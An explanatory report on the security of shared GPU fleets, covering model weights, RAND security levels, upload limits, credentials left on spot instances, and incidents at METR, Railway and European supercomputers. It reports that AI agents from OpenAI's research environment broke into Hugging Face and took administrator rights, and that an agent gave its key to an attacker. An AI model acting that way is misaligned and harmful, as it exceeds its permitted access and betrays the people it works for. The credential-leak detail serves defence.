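# Security of shared GPU fleets: concentrated training data and model weights, and credentials left on rented machines

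## What a GPU fleet holds and how it is shared

A GPU fleet is a large pool of servers with accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies and universities use these fleets to train models, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. They then run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Few organisations have a fleet to themselves. Research teams share one with colleagues, and many companies rent theirs from a cloud provider whose other customers use the same building and network, and sometimes the same machine. This sharing is a security problem because a fleet holds some of the most valuable files in the industry, while its machines pass quickly from one user to the next and the credentials that gave access to those files may still work afterwards.

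### The parts of a training cluster

A node is one server in a fleet and typically holds eight GPUs. A cluster is a group of nodes that can work on one job together. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. NIST first drew up this scheme for scientific supercomputers.

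In the computing zone, the network matters nearly as much as the chips. During training, each GPU calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and the GPUs must combine their corrections before any of them can take the next step. One slow link keeps thousands of expensive chips waiting. So NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, joins the GPUs within a node or rack, and a network such as InfiniBand or high-speed Ethernet joins the racks. The network cards can read and write another node's memory directly, bypassing the operating system. This saves time but also hides the traffic from ordinary security software on the node.

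Training data often sits in object storage, a service that keeps each file as a labelled object and does little more than store and retrieve it. Faster file systems supplement it. Jobs also write checkpoints to the shared storage, which are saved copies of a model and its training state from which training can resume. Jobs need frequent checkpoints because hardware in the largest centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed node can halt a run of several weeks.

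A scheduler assigns jobs to nodes. On supercomputer-style clusters this is usually Slurm. A user asks for, say, 64 nodes, and Slurm queues the job until they are free. Kubernetes, which comes from web services, keeps a set of programs running and restarts them on other nodes when a node fails. Both are part of the control plane, the software that decides which jobs run where and who may change them. Anyone who controls it can start a program on any node it manages, with access to whatever data and keys that node can reach, so it is much more useful to an intruder than any single GPU server.

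### Who shares it, and on what terms

A tenant is any customer, team or user that shares infrastructure with others. In a company's own cluster, the tenants are colleagues. A university cluster may serve dozens of laboratories, and its users change as students graduate. In a cloud, the tenants are strangers and may be competitors.

Much GPU renting now goes through neoclouds, cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and NVIDIA among their customers and puts the past year's deals at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of these companies run the world's largest clouds themselves, which suggests that GPUs are scarce. A developer that rents from several providers also relies on each provider,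 and each provider's subcontractors, to keep its files secure.

Customers who want guaranteed capacity reserve machines for a fixed term of months or years. Others rent on-demand machines by the hour without commitment, usually at a higher price. Spot instances are the cheapest, but the provider may take them back at short notice. A training job can tolerate this because it saves checkpoints and can resume from the latest one on new machines. Over a few weeks, the job may run on many physical servers, and it has to give each one access to its storage, sometimes with keys that still work after the machine has been returned.

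What stands between two tenants depends on the kind of machine they rent:

- Bare metal is a whole physical server, with no virtual machine between customer and hardware.
- A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. A program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the other virtual machines on the server.
- A container is a packaged program that shares the host's kernel with other programs. It starts quickly and wastes little, but a flaw in that one kernel can expose everybody on the machine.

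Some operators cut finer still and let tenants share a single accelerator in fractions, to keep it busy.

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier developers generally use bare metal and give the neocloud's staff no more than read-only access. The same analysts tested 25 providers in 2026 and got past the separation between tenants at some of them. Bare metal solves only part of the problem, because customers who have a server to themselves usually still share a network, a storage service and a management system with others. Other tenants are also not the only concern. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way problem of trust: users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights safe from theft and sabotage, and the operator has to run code from both without letting it harm the data centre.

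### Why the valuable files end up together

Organisations share GPUs largely because of cost. Slides from the Southern California Linux Expo of March 2026 give $30,000 to $40,000 for one H100, a widely used NVIDIA training GPU, and more than $70 million for a cluster of 2,048. At the slides' rental prices of $5 to $12 per GPU-hour, that cluster costs roughly $250,000 to $590,000 a day whether or not it does useful work. To avoid paying for idle GPUs, organisations run everyone's projects on a shared fleet around the clock, which puts everyone's data there too.

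The other reason is technical. GPUs that exchange corrections at every step must be close together or joined by extraordinary links. For example, Microsoft connects separate data centres with dedicated fibre to train one model. Every node also needs access to the same data and checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) accordingly treats frontier training centres as a separate class, with an unprecedented concentration of value in their hardware, weights, algorithms and training data.

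A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, needs 2 terabytes (TB) to store those weights at two bytes each. A checkpoint is much larger because it must also preserve the state of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. With Adam, a common optimizer, a checkpoint typically stores four values per parameter: a 2-byte working copy, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages of past corrections.

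2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the whole model

A node with eight 80 GB GPUs has 0.64 TB of GPU memory, so the training state alone would fill 22 such nodes. A real run uses far more, since the GPUs also need memory for their calculations. An intruder who read all the GPU memory on one node would get only a fragment of the model.

However, the same node also holds a credential for the shared storage. After a failure, any node may have to load any part of the last checkpoint, so the simplest arrangement is to give every node a credential that can read the whole checkpoint. An attacker who compromises one node out of hundreds may then be able to copy the entire model.

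A 10 Gbit/s connection can copy the 2 TB of weights in about 27 minutes and the full 14 TB checkpoint in a little over three hours. A thief who only wants to run the model can skip the optimizer state and round the weights to four bits each, which lowers the model's quality somewhat but reduces the copy to 0.5 TB and the transfer to under seven minutes. These times assume that the connection carries no other traffic and that nobody is monitoring it. But 10 Gbit/s is modest for a cluster. To save a 14 TB checkpoint within one minute, the nodes together have to send more than 230 gigabytes per second to storage.

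### What an intruder may want

Model weights are the obvious target for a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains that weights matter more than a model's other ingredients because they are the product of all of them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs, but needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power for inference. The report put the cost of inference at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The thief also escapes any monitoring and safeguards the developer had placed around the model.

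RAND ranked training data lower, partly because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. That reasoning applies better to a frontier laboratory than to the ordinary tenant of a rented cluster. When a hospital adapts an open model to its patients' records, the original weights are already public, but the records are confidential. Such collections can also be far smaller than 2 TB, which makes them quicker to steal.

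Many intruders want neither the training data nor the model weights. *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats*, by Huq, Lin and colleagues at Trend Micro, names cryptocurrency mining as by far the most common motive for hijacking GPUs in the cloud. Trend Micro sells security products and the survey gives no counts, but the claim is plausible because an attacker can profit from mining on any GPU without knowing whose model was running there. Even so, someone who can run a miner on a node can usually also read the files and keys that the node's jobs can read.

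A training job commonly carries credentials for storage, code repositories and the services where teams publish models, and these are valuable in themselves. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. According to a reconstruction by Nanos and colleagues, the agents uploaded a malicious file that made a data-processing program return its environment settings, along with all the credentials and source code on that worker. The worker did nothing more sensitive than prepare datasets for display, but the agents used what they took from it to run their own code on the workers. About 13 hours later they had administrator rights on several of the company's Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face has not explained how they gained those rights.

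### RAND's security levels and what followed them

The field still uses vocabulary introduced in a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

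| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks without a particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions |

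RAND listed the measures it considered a minimum for each level, and several bear directly on shared fleets. At SL2 a developer keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, which RAND regarded as a precondition for many other controls. Concentration is therefore partly deliberate, because fewer copies are easier to monitor. A year later, in the May 2025 talk *Security*, the speaker noted that some laboratories' weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, and expected the weights to move back into the data centres. SL3 adds dedicated devices for the weights and approval by several people for sensitive access. A node that strangers rent by the hour probably could not meet the requirement for dedicated devices.

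RAND did not offer the levels as a standard, and it wrote them for model developers, not for the companies that rent machines to those developers. It considered only the theft of weights. RAND has since extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the design knowledge behind a model, which is much harder to confine because it sits in code, documents and people's heads. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers, who are drawing up a roadmap and standard for SL5.

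Developers also wrote their own policies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls the company introduced for the launch of Claude Opus 4. (Its AI Safety Levels, or ASL, are a separate scale that ties protections to how dangerous a model's abilities are.) An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It expressly excluded states that target the company with novel attacks, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. The protection is therefore roughly RAND's SL3, except that it doesn't cover those insiders.

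Data centres still lack a common security standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called for one, and Guo and Tomlinson found none in July 2026. Their draft is a first step and covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, power supply, staff and supply chain to other work. NIST (2026) scheduled workshop talks that month on three candidates in development: a RAND standard for SL3, an SL5 overlay (a set of requirements that supplements an existing standard) and a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

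RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes the most demanding design so far, a purpose-built SL5 facility with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND maintains that operators could build such facilities today with proven technology. They would serve finished models, though, and a training cluster shared by many teams is close to the opposite of this design.

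### Limits on outbound bandwidth

One defence relies on the size of the weights. Unlike emails or source code, a frontier model is too large to slip out unnoticed, and a thief cannot memorise it. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from Redwood Research, argues that if the servers running a model can send out only a limited total amount of data, an attacker could control them completely and still not get the weights out. RAND had included hardware-enforced limits on output rate in its SL4 benchmark the same year.

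To make the theft of 2 TB of weights take 30 days, an operator has to cap all outbound traffic at about 6 Mbit/s, less than many home connections can upload. Whether a service can run under that cap depends on its size. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 Mbit/s for the text alone, and at that rate the weights could be copied out in just under six days. A thief who used the whole channel would stop every customer from getting answers, which somebody would notice. A patient thief would use only the capacity left between normal traffic and the cap, so the operator has to keep that gap small.

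Such a limit also works on encrypted traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that limits of this kind depend only on the amount and rate of communication, not its content. The paper also traces the idea from the 2024 proposal to Anthropic's adoption of it.

Anthropic called its own limits on outgoing data preliminary and the most experimental of the measures it described. In May 2025 it did not yet claim that the limits would stop a theft, but it expected to reach, over time, rates low enough to make copying the weights without detection very difficult. It reported that setting the limits had already improved its ability to detect intrusions, because its engineers had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation because it might later have to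 keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Rate-limited gateways are harder to use on a rented fleet, because the provider controls the outer gateway and some of its tenants have good reasons to move terabytes through it every day. Guo and Tomlinson mention them only as an option for some high-security centres. The limit has to enclose the storage as well as the nodes, since checkpoints must travel between the two at full speed. It also protects only large files, since a sensitive dataset of a few gigabytes may fit under the cap and a storage key is a few dozen characters long. A thief with that key can download the checkpoint to another computer as fast as the storage service allows, unless the service refuses requests from outside the cluster.

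## A training job on spot instances: which credentials outlast the machine

A team that trains on spot instances gives its storage key to many more machines than it uses at once. In a hypothetical job, a company fine-tunes, or trains further, an open model with 70 billion parameters on 500 gigabytes (GB) of its own confidential customer records. It rents 16 spot nodes with eight GPUs each for ten days. Every day the provider takes back ten nodes, and the company's software starts ten replacements.

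16 + 10 × 10 = 116 machines

If every machine starts with the same storage key, 116 machines will have held it, although the company never ran more than 16 at once.

Real jobs may lose more nodes or far fewer. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* gives eviction rates per hour and uses 10% as an example. Losing ten nodes a day out of 16 is about 2.6% an hour. At 10%, the same job would lose 38 nodes a day and use 400 machines in all. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* describes the probability of losing a machine as generally low, but variable by day and location. Teams accept the interruptions because of the discount, which can reach 91% at Google, for example.

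The 116 spot machines run for 3,840 node-hours in total, the same as 16 reserved nodes over ten days, so they give an intruder no more running time to attack. But the spot job has more of everything that comes with each machine, such as disks, startup logs and physical servers that go back to the provider.

### From the image to the checkpoint

Each of the 116 machines starts from a machine image, a saved disk with an operating system, GPU drivers and the team's software. Somebody usually makes the image by setting up one machine by hand and saving its disk, which includes whatever that person stored or typed during setup, such as a login file for the storage service, a token for the code repository or the command history. The nodes of a large job often start programs on each other over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, so the image may also contain a private SSH key that gives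 access to all the other nodes. Deleting these files from a running node leaves them in the image, so every replacement still gets a copy, as does anyone with whom the team shares the image.

When a machine boots, it runs a startup script that fetches the latest code, connects the shared storage and launches the job. Writing a password into this script is a convenient way to give it to every machine. But the script is stored in the machine's settings, which programs on the machine can usually read through the metadata service, a local address that also supplies temporary credentials. On Google Cloud, a managed instance group can recreate lost machines from a template. If the template contains the script, the password remains there after all the machines are gone.

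A job on Amazon's cloud, AWS, often doesn't need a stored key. The team gives the machine a role, a named set of permissions, and the program asks the metadata service for credentials that carry them. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes these credentials as an access key, a secret key and a session token with an expiry time. AWS replaces them automatically and makes the new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires. However, any process on the machine can request them, including one that an intruder started. A role also works only with services that accept AWS credentials, so the job needs other credentials if the company keeps its data with another provider or fetches code and models from outside services.

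The training program commonly receives its credentials as environment variables, named settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. It passes them on to its helper programs, and a debugging tool or crash report may print them into a log. Teams send logs to shared storage so that they can read them after a node has disappeared. Other tools save the credentials in a configuration file in the user's home directory. On many clusters this directory is on a network file system that every node can reach, so the file survives the loss of a node.

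Environment variables are an attractive target because their names reveal what they hold. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the intruder decrypted the variables of up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, about 100,000, and searched for names that matched the keys of AI providers. Railway estimates that the thieves then used US$740,000 of AI services without paying. Railway isn't a GPU fleet, but training jobs use the same kind of variable, often under the same names.

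A checkpoint from a typical Adam run takes 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of the hypothetical job's model takes up 980 GB, and each of the 16 nodes writes about 61 GB of it. Anyone who holds a key that allows both reading and writing can overwrite the model as well as copy it.

### The reclaim notice and the disks

AWS normally gives two minutes' warning before it takes back a spot machine. It recommends that the job check for the warning every five seconds, in the metadata service or in a feed of cloud events (*Spot Instance interruption notices*). AWS sends the warnings on a best-effort basis, and it may take back a machine before the warning arrives (*Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions*). Google by default gives no separate notice. It signals the machine to shut down and allows up to 30 seconds for this, though an optional 120-second notice is in preview. Microsoft's Azure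 gives up to 30 seconds' notice if the machine's owner has opted in to notifications.

To save 61 GB, a node has to write about 2 GB per second if it has 30 seconds, or about 0.5 GB per second if it has two minutes. Teams therefore rely on their regular checkpoints and use whatever warning they get to save a little more progress. A script could also delete the keys during the warning period, but it would take time away from saving the checkpoint, and it wouldn't run if the machine shut down without warning.

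What remains on disk depends on the provider and on settings a team may never have checked. AWS documents its defaults in *Behavior of Spot Instance interruptions* and in its rules for disks.

| Cloud | Usual warning | What the provider does by default | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 2 minutes | Terminates the machine | Sometimes the extra disks, not the system disk |
| Google Cloud | Shutdown period of up to 30 seconds | Stops the machine | Persistent disks |
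| Microsoft Azure | Up to 30 seconds | Stops the machine and releases its hardware | Attached disks, but not temporary local data |

According to AWS's *Preserve data when an instance is terminated*, AWS by default deletes an extra disk at termination if the user attached it at launch with the command-line tool. It keeps the disk if the user attached it at launch through the web console, or attached it later by either method. But in a help article about spot machines, AWS says it deletes all attached disks by default. A team has to check the setting on its own disks to know whether they will be deleted.

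Advice on reliability can also leave more disks behind. AWS's *Why did Amazon EC2 interrupt my Spot Instance?* tells users who want to restore a lost machine to turn off automatic deletion of its disks. If the company did this and started every replacement from a fresh disk, it would have 100 detached disks after ten days, each perhaps with the storage key in a log or configuration file. AWS charges for these disks, so somebody may notice them on the bill. Until then, anyone with the right permissions in the company's account can attach a disk to a new machine and read it, or make a snapshot, a copy that remains after the disk is deleted.

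AWS users can choose to have the machine stopped instead of terminated. AWS then keeps its disks and restarts it when there is capacity again. This is convenient for a long job, but the machine returns with everything that was on its disks, including any SSH key an intruder added to get back in.

### Why the restart tempts teams to store a key

Ten reclaims a day average one every 2.4 hours, including nights and weekends. When one node disappears, the 120 GPUs on the other 15 nodes sit idle until it is replaced. If a person had to approve each replacement's login on a phone, someone would have to be available around the clock to give 100 approvals.

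A stored key avoids this. It has to work for the whole run, because an expiry on day six would stop the job, so the easiest choice is a key that never expires. All replacement machines start from the same image or template, so they all carry the same key. Machines can now exchange an identity for short-lived tokens without a person present, but this takes more setup than pasting a key into a script.

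The shared key makes theft harder to spot. The company sees one key in the storage service's access log, used from a changing set of addresses, about ten of them new each day. A thief's computer would add one more new address, and it would read the same files a replacement node reads when it loads a checkpoint.

Replacing the key partway through is also awkward, because the company must put the new key on the 16 running nodes and in the image, the template and any script that carries the old one. If it forgets one of these, the job continues until the next reclaim and then fails to restart. After day ten there is less pressure to act, and people hesitate to cancel a key when they don't know which other jobs use it.

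### Three meanings of "leftover"

A credential that outlasts its machine may be any of three things, and each exposes it to different people.

A credential may be on storage that outlasts the machine, such as a detached disk, a snapshot, an image, a log archive or a shared home directory. This storage is still in the customer's account, where colleagues and contractors with access can read it, as can an intruder. If the team makes an image or snapshot public, anybody can read it. Deleting the credential from this storage helps if nobody has already copied it.

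The secret may also be on hardware that the provider passes to another customer. In *Features and benefits of Amazon EBS volumes*, AWS promises to overwrite the physical storage behind a deleted disk before assigning it to a new one, so the next customer could read the old data only if this process failed. The promise covers network disks, and a GPU server's memory and firmware must be wiped separately.

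Somebody could also have copied the credential while the machine was running. The copy works from the thief's own computer until it expires or someone revokes it. Deleting the disks or wiping the server, however carefully, doesn't affect it. This is the most dangerous of the three cases for the invented job, because the thief needs no further access to the company's machines.

### How long a stolen copy keeps working

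In the AWS post *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration*, an employee copied the role credentials from one virtual machine to another in an unrelated AWS account. The second machine could then list the files in a private storage area, which it had failed to do just before. AWS's monitoring service raised an alert shortly afterwards, as the demonstration was meant to show. The post gives six hours as the maximum life of such credentials, but its sample credentials are valid for about 6 hours and 19 minutes.

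Terminating the machine does not appear to shorten the life of a copied credential. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* states that temporary credentials are valid until they expire, and that an owner who wants to stop them sooner has to change the permissions behind them. The monitoring post does suggest terminating a compromised machine, but to stop the attacker from collecting new credentials when the old ones expire. A team should therefore assume that a copied credential works until it expires.

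Suppose an intruder gets into one of the 16 nodes on the third day of the job. The node has an AWS role, and its image contains a long-lived key to a storage service outside AWS where the company keeps a second copy of its data and checkpoints.

| Time | Event | Copied role credential | Copied storage key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3, 09:00 | The node receives a role credential that expires at 15:00 | – | – |
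| 10:00 | The intruder copies both credentials | Works | Works |
| 11:58 | AWS announces that it will take the node back | Works | Works |
| 12:00 | AWS terminates the node | Works | Works |
| 15:00 | The role credential expires | Fails | Works |
| Day 10 | The job ends | Fails | Works until someone revokes it |

The role credential outlasts the machine by three hours. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, a thief needs less than seven minutes to copy the 500 GB of customer records and about 13 minutes to copy the checkpoint of the half-trained model, so three hours is enough to steal everything the role can read on day three. The expiry prevents a thief who has only the role credential from coming back for later data. A thief with the storage key can return a week later for the finished model, and next year for whatever the company stores there by then.

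The expiry protects less if the role has more permissions than the job needs. AWS warns that, depending on those permissions, an attacker may be able to create new users or roles. An intruder who does this within the three hours no longer needs the original credential.

Suppose the company notices the theft at 13:00. All 16 nodes share one role, and AWS offers a button that revokes every session of a role that began before that moment. Cloud security specialist Mogull (2023) showed in *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things* that this cuts off both the thief and the legitimate program, because the metadata service doesn't detect the revocation and keeps supplying the revoked credentials until they expire. Giving the machines a new role and blocking the old one also failed in his test, because the program had kept the old credentials in memory. The security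 company Uptycs found that the old credentials could persist for up to 54 minutes after such a swap.

AWS also lets an owner block only one session, if the owner knows which machine the copy came from. Otherwise, the company could revoke all the sessions, discard all 16 nodes and resume from the last checkpoint on new machines. This is easier for a spot job than for many other programs, because its team has already arranged for it to survive the loss of any node. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the revocation does not affect anyone who takes on the role more than about 30 seconds later.

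### Credentials on Azure Machine Learning machines

Researchers at Trend Micro found several of these leftovers in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's managed service for building and training models. Each project has a workspace with its own storage account, which holds the datasets, models, scripts and logs. Users work on compute instances, ready-made development machines that Microsoft maintains, and the service connects the same shared folder to all of them.

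To connect the folder, a compute instance ran a command that contained the storage account's main access key as its password. Surana, in *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service*, found the key in plain text in the startup error log. He also found it in the system's authorisation log, because the instance had run the command with administrator rights and Linux records such commands in full. Microsoft fixed both leaks, but while checking the fixes, Surana found the key again in the settings files of two maintenance programs that Microsoft installs on each instance.

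Surana also found users' own tokens in the log of the instance's web server. When a user closed a terminal window in the browser, the browser sent the token in a web address, which the server logged. These tokens lasted about 90 minutes on average. The default user on an instance can obtain administrator rights, and workspace members can edit one another's notebooks and scripts, so a colleague could have taken the token and acted as its owner. Surana considers the whole workspace compromised if one instance, one user or the shared folder is compromised.

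Such logs don't always stay within the company. On a public GitHub page for an older Microsoft service, Surana found that a user had been asked for the output and error logs from the same startup directory to help solve a problem. Anyone who posted those logs without reading them closely might have published a storage key.

The most persistent credential was a certificate with its private key, which each instance used to identify itself to Microsoft's management system. Surana and Fiser, in *You Can't See Me*, tried to use the pair from a computer elsewhere. Their first attempt failed, but requests in the format used by another maintenance program worked and let them fetch the storage account's access key. The usual response to a leaked key is to replace it, which Azure allows at any time. When the researchers did this, they could still fetch the new key with the old certificate.

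They could also obtain tokens for the instance's managed identity, Azure's counterpart to an AWS role. A managed identity is supposed to make stored keys unnecessary, and only the machine that has it should be able to request its tokens. In the sign-in logs, a request from outside looked almost the same as a legitimate one, and the logs gave no network address. The certificate was valid for two years after the instance was created. The researchers found no way to cancel it earlier except by deleting the instance.

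Trend Micro's bug-reporting programme told Microsoft about the certificate flaw in April 2023. Microsoft considered it low-severity and had patched it by January 2024, so the certificate no longer works outside its instance. The two posts are evidence of what an attacker could have done, but they report no theft by this route.

Surana and Fiser mention a real exposure in the same kind of storage. Microsoft's AI researchers had shared a link containing an access token with far too many permissions, which exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive information. Surana and Fiser concluded from the names of the storage account and its folders that the account probably belonged to an Azure Machine Learning workspace. The token also allowed changes to the files, so anyone with the link could have replaced the models stored there.

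### The theft of METR's key, and how quickly thieves use one

In March 2026, there was a theft from a rented machine at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal virtual machine on EC2, AWS's machine-rental service. The machine held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had put the agents' control page on the internet behind a Google login. An AI system had written most of the application ("vibe-coding"), and a flaw in it silently switched the login off, leaving the page open to everyone for several days.

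METR suspects that the attacker found the machine by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the machine to get back in later, and used the agent's key for three weeks. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, but they would otherwise have cost about $600,000.

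METR says it took so long to notice because its tests regularly use enormous amounts of model output and produce many spurious error messages, so unusual traffic didn't stand out. Not all users of its dashboard could see the requests the developer had rejected for exceeding a limit. There was no bill to attract attention, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or unreleased models, which METR keeps behind separate barriers, and METR believes the attacker obtained only the one key.

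When METR traced the usage to the researcher's machine, it stopped the machine and copied its disk for the investigation. It then replaced all the credentials it found there. On a spot instance with AWS's default settings, the system disk would have been deleted when the instance was terminated. A company whose key leaked from a node that ran for a day and a half might notice the misuse on its bill only after the disk was gone.

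Other thieves have been much faster. In 2024 the company Permiso deliberately published one of its own AWS keys on GitHub and recorded what happened. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that within minutes somebody was using the key to run a paid sex-chat service, which made over 75,000 successful model requests in two days. By late 2026 thieves had automated the search as well. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, citing an Amazon report, describes how attackers' AI agents spent about a month from 3 October collecting keys from exposed AI applications and testing whether they worked. They pooled the working keys and charged the search's own model requests to them.

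None of these incidents began with a reclaimed spot GPU machine. METR's researcher was still using the machine when the attacker found it, and METR doesn't describe it as a spot instance or as having GPUs. Railway lost its customers' keys from its own central systems. The Azure findings came from researchers working on development machines. The steps in the invented job are well documented, since providers keep disks by default and AWS has shown that copied credentials work elsewhere, but it is an inference that a thief could combine them to steal a model from a spot job. It is hard to know how often this has happened, partly because the machine and its logs may disappear before anyone looks.

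### Reserved machines collect users and keys

A company that reserves the same 16 nodes for a year avoids most of this turnover. It replaces a node only when the hardware fails or needs maintenance, and it usually has more warning. Google, for instance, gives an hour's notice before maintenance on standard GPU machines. The storage key reaches perhaps 20 machines instead of 116, and there are few detached disks to forget.

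A reserved node is rarely wiped between users. Over a year, several teams may log in and leave SSH keys, access tokens and command histories in their home directories. Some team members change projects or leave the company, and their keys continue to work unless someone removes them. An intruder who gets in during the eleventh month finds what has accumulated since the first. An SSH key that the intruder adds will also still be there the following week, whereas on a spot node it is deleted with the system disk when AWS terminates the node.

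The team running a spot job has to write down how to rebuild a node from nothing, because the software has to do it ten times a day. That gives the team a short list of places to look for the storage key, even if it then has to change the key in all of them. There may be no such list for a reserved node that people have adjusted by hand for months. In the invented job, a machine lasts 33 hours on average, and deleting it would have cancelled its Azure certificate. The same certificate would have worked for two years on a development machine that a researcher kept.

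## Replacing stored keys with credentials that expire

In May 2020, supercomputer centres across Europe shut out their users because intruders were moving from one centre to the next with stolen SSH logins. The machines were used more for general science than for AI, but people log in to many GPU clusters in the same way. Several centres have since replaced permanent keys with logins that expire within a day. A spot job can replace its stored key in a similar way, although nobody is there to log in when a replacement node starts at night.

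### The supercomputer intrusions of 2020

At ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, the incident lasted from 11 to 21 May. After a warning from another site, the manufacturer found traces of an exploit, and the operators took the machine offline (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*). Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) kept its computers running but disconnected them from the outside, so scientists couldn't fetch their results. The intruders had broken into many European centres months earlier, between November 2019 and March 2020 (Buchmüller, 2020, *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*).

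An SSH login relies on a pair of keys. The user copies the public key to every machine they want to enter and keeps the private key secret. A passphrase can protect the private key, but it is optional, and without one anyone who copies the file can log in. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, points to two files that SSH keeps in a user's home directory. One lists the systems the user has connected to, and the other may contain the address, username and key for each of them. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so an intruder who can read both files learns which other systems to try. A centre's administrators see only the public key, so they can't tell whether the private key has a passphrase or which computers hold a copy.

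Davenport told his university that the attackers had probably reached its cluster from other centres where its users had accounts. The director of LRZ gave a similar account in the centre's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020). The intruders may also have recorded logins as people typed or used them. Engström, who worked at a Swedish centre that had escaped the attack, wrote in *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad* (2020) that intruders elsewhere logged credentials from outgoing SSH connections. However, WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that investigators could not confirm how the attackers had first stolen the logins.

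According to Buchmüller, on most of the compromised systems the intruders left a backdoor that gave any ordinary user root rights, or full control of the machine. A second program removed their traces from the logs. When Bath put its cluster back into service on 22 May, its staff didn't know how the intruders had first obtained root rights. Six years later, Davenport wrote that people without access to classified information still didn't know.

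The attackers' motive is also unclear. EGI (2020), a federation of European research data centres, said on 20 May that it had no evidence of intrusions at its own members. Its security team had published findings on two incidents that might or might not be connected. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the findings, the attackers used compromised machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero and to relay other traffic. LRZ's director called mining an unproven hypothesis and said his staff would have noticed a jump in power consumption. Davenport suspected the mining was camouflage.

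The two incidents may explain some of this disagreement. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) links the mining server to the first incident and the backdoor and log cleaner to the second. A British centre sent Bath the digital fingerprint of the log cleaner it had found, which is also on Cado Security's list. The British intrusions therefore probably belonged to the second incident, for which there is less evidence of mining. But both incidents involved logins from the same compromised computer at a university in Kraków, so one group may have been behind both.

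Because nobody could tell which private keys the intruders had copied, several centres cancelled every user's keys. ARCHER reset all passwords and SSH keys, and self-service account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May. The Flemish centres found nothing unusual but still revoked every key uploaded before 20 May, according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020). LRZ issued new passwords and keys, and at first allowed logins only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when staff could watch more closely.

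### Logins that last a day or less

British research software engineers discussed multi-factor login two weeks after the attack. This method requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen key alone isn't enough. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record a worry that it would delay research. Programs that manage long series of jobs or copy large datasets open SSH connections repeatedly and can't answer a phone prompt. The engineers listed SSH certificates among the possible solutions.

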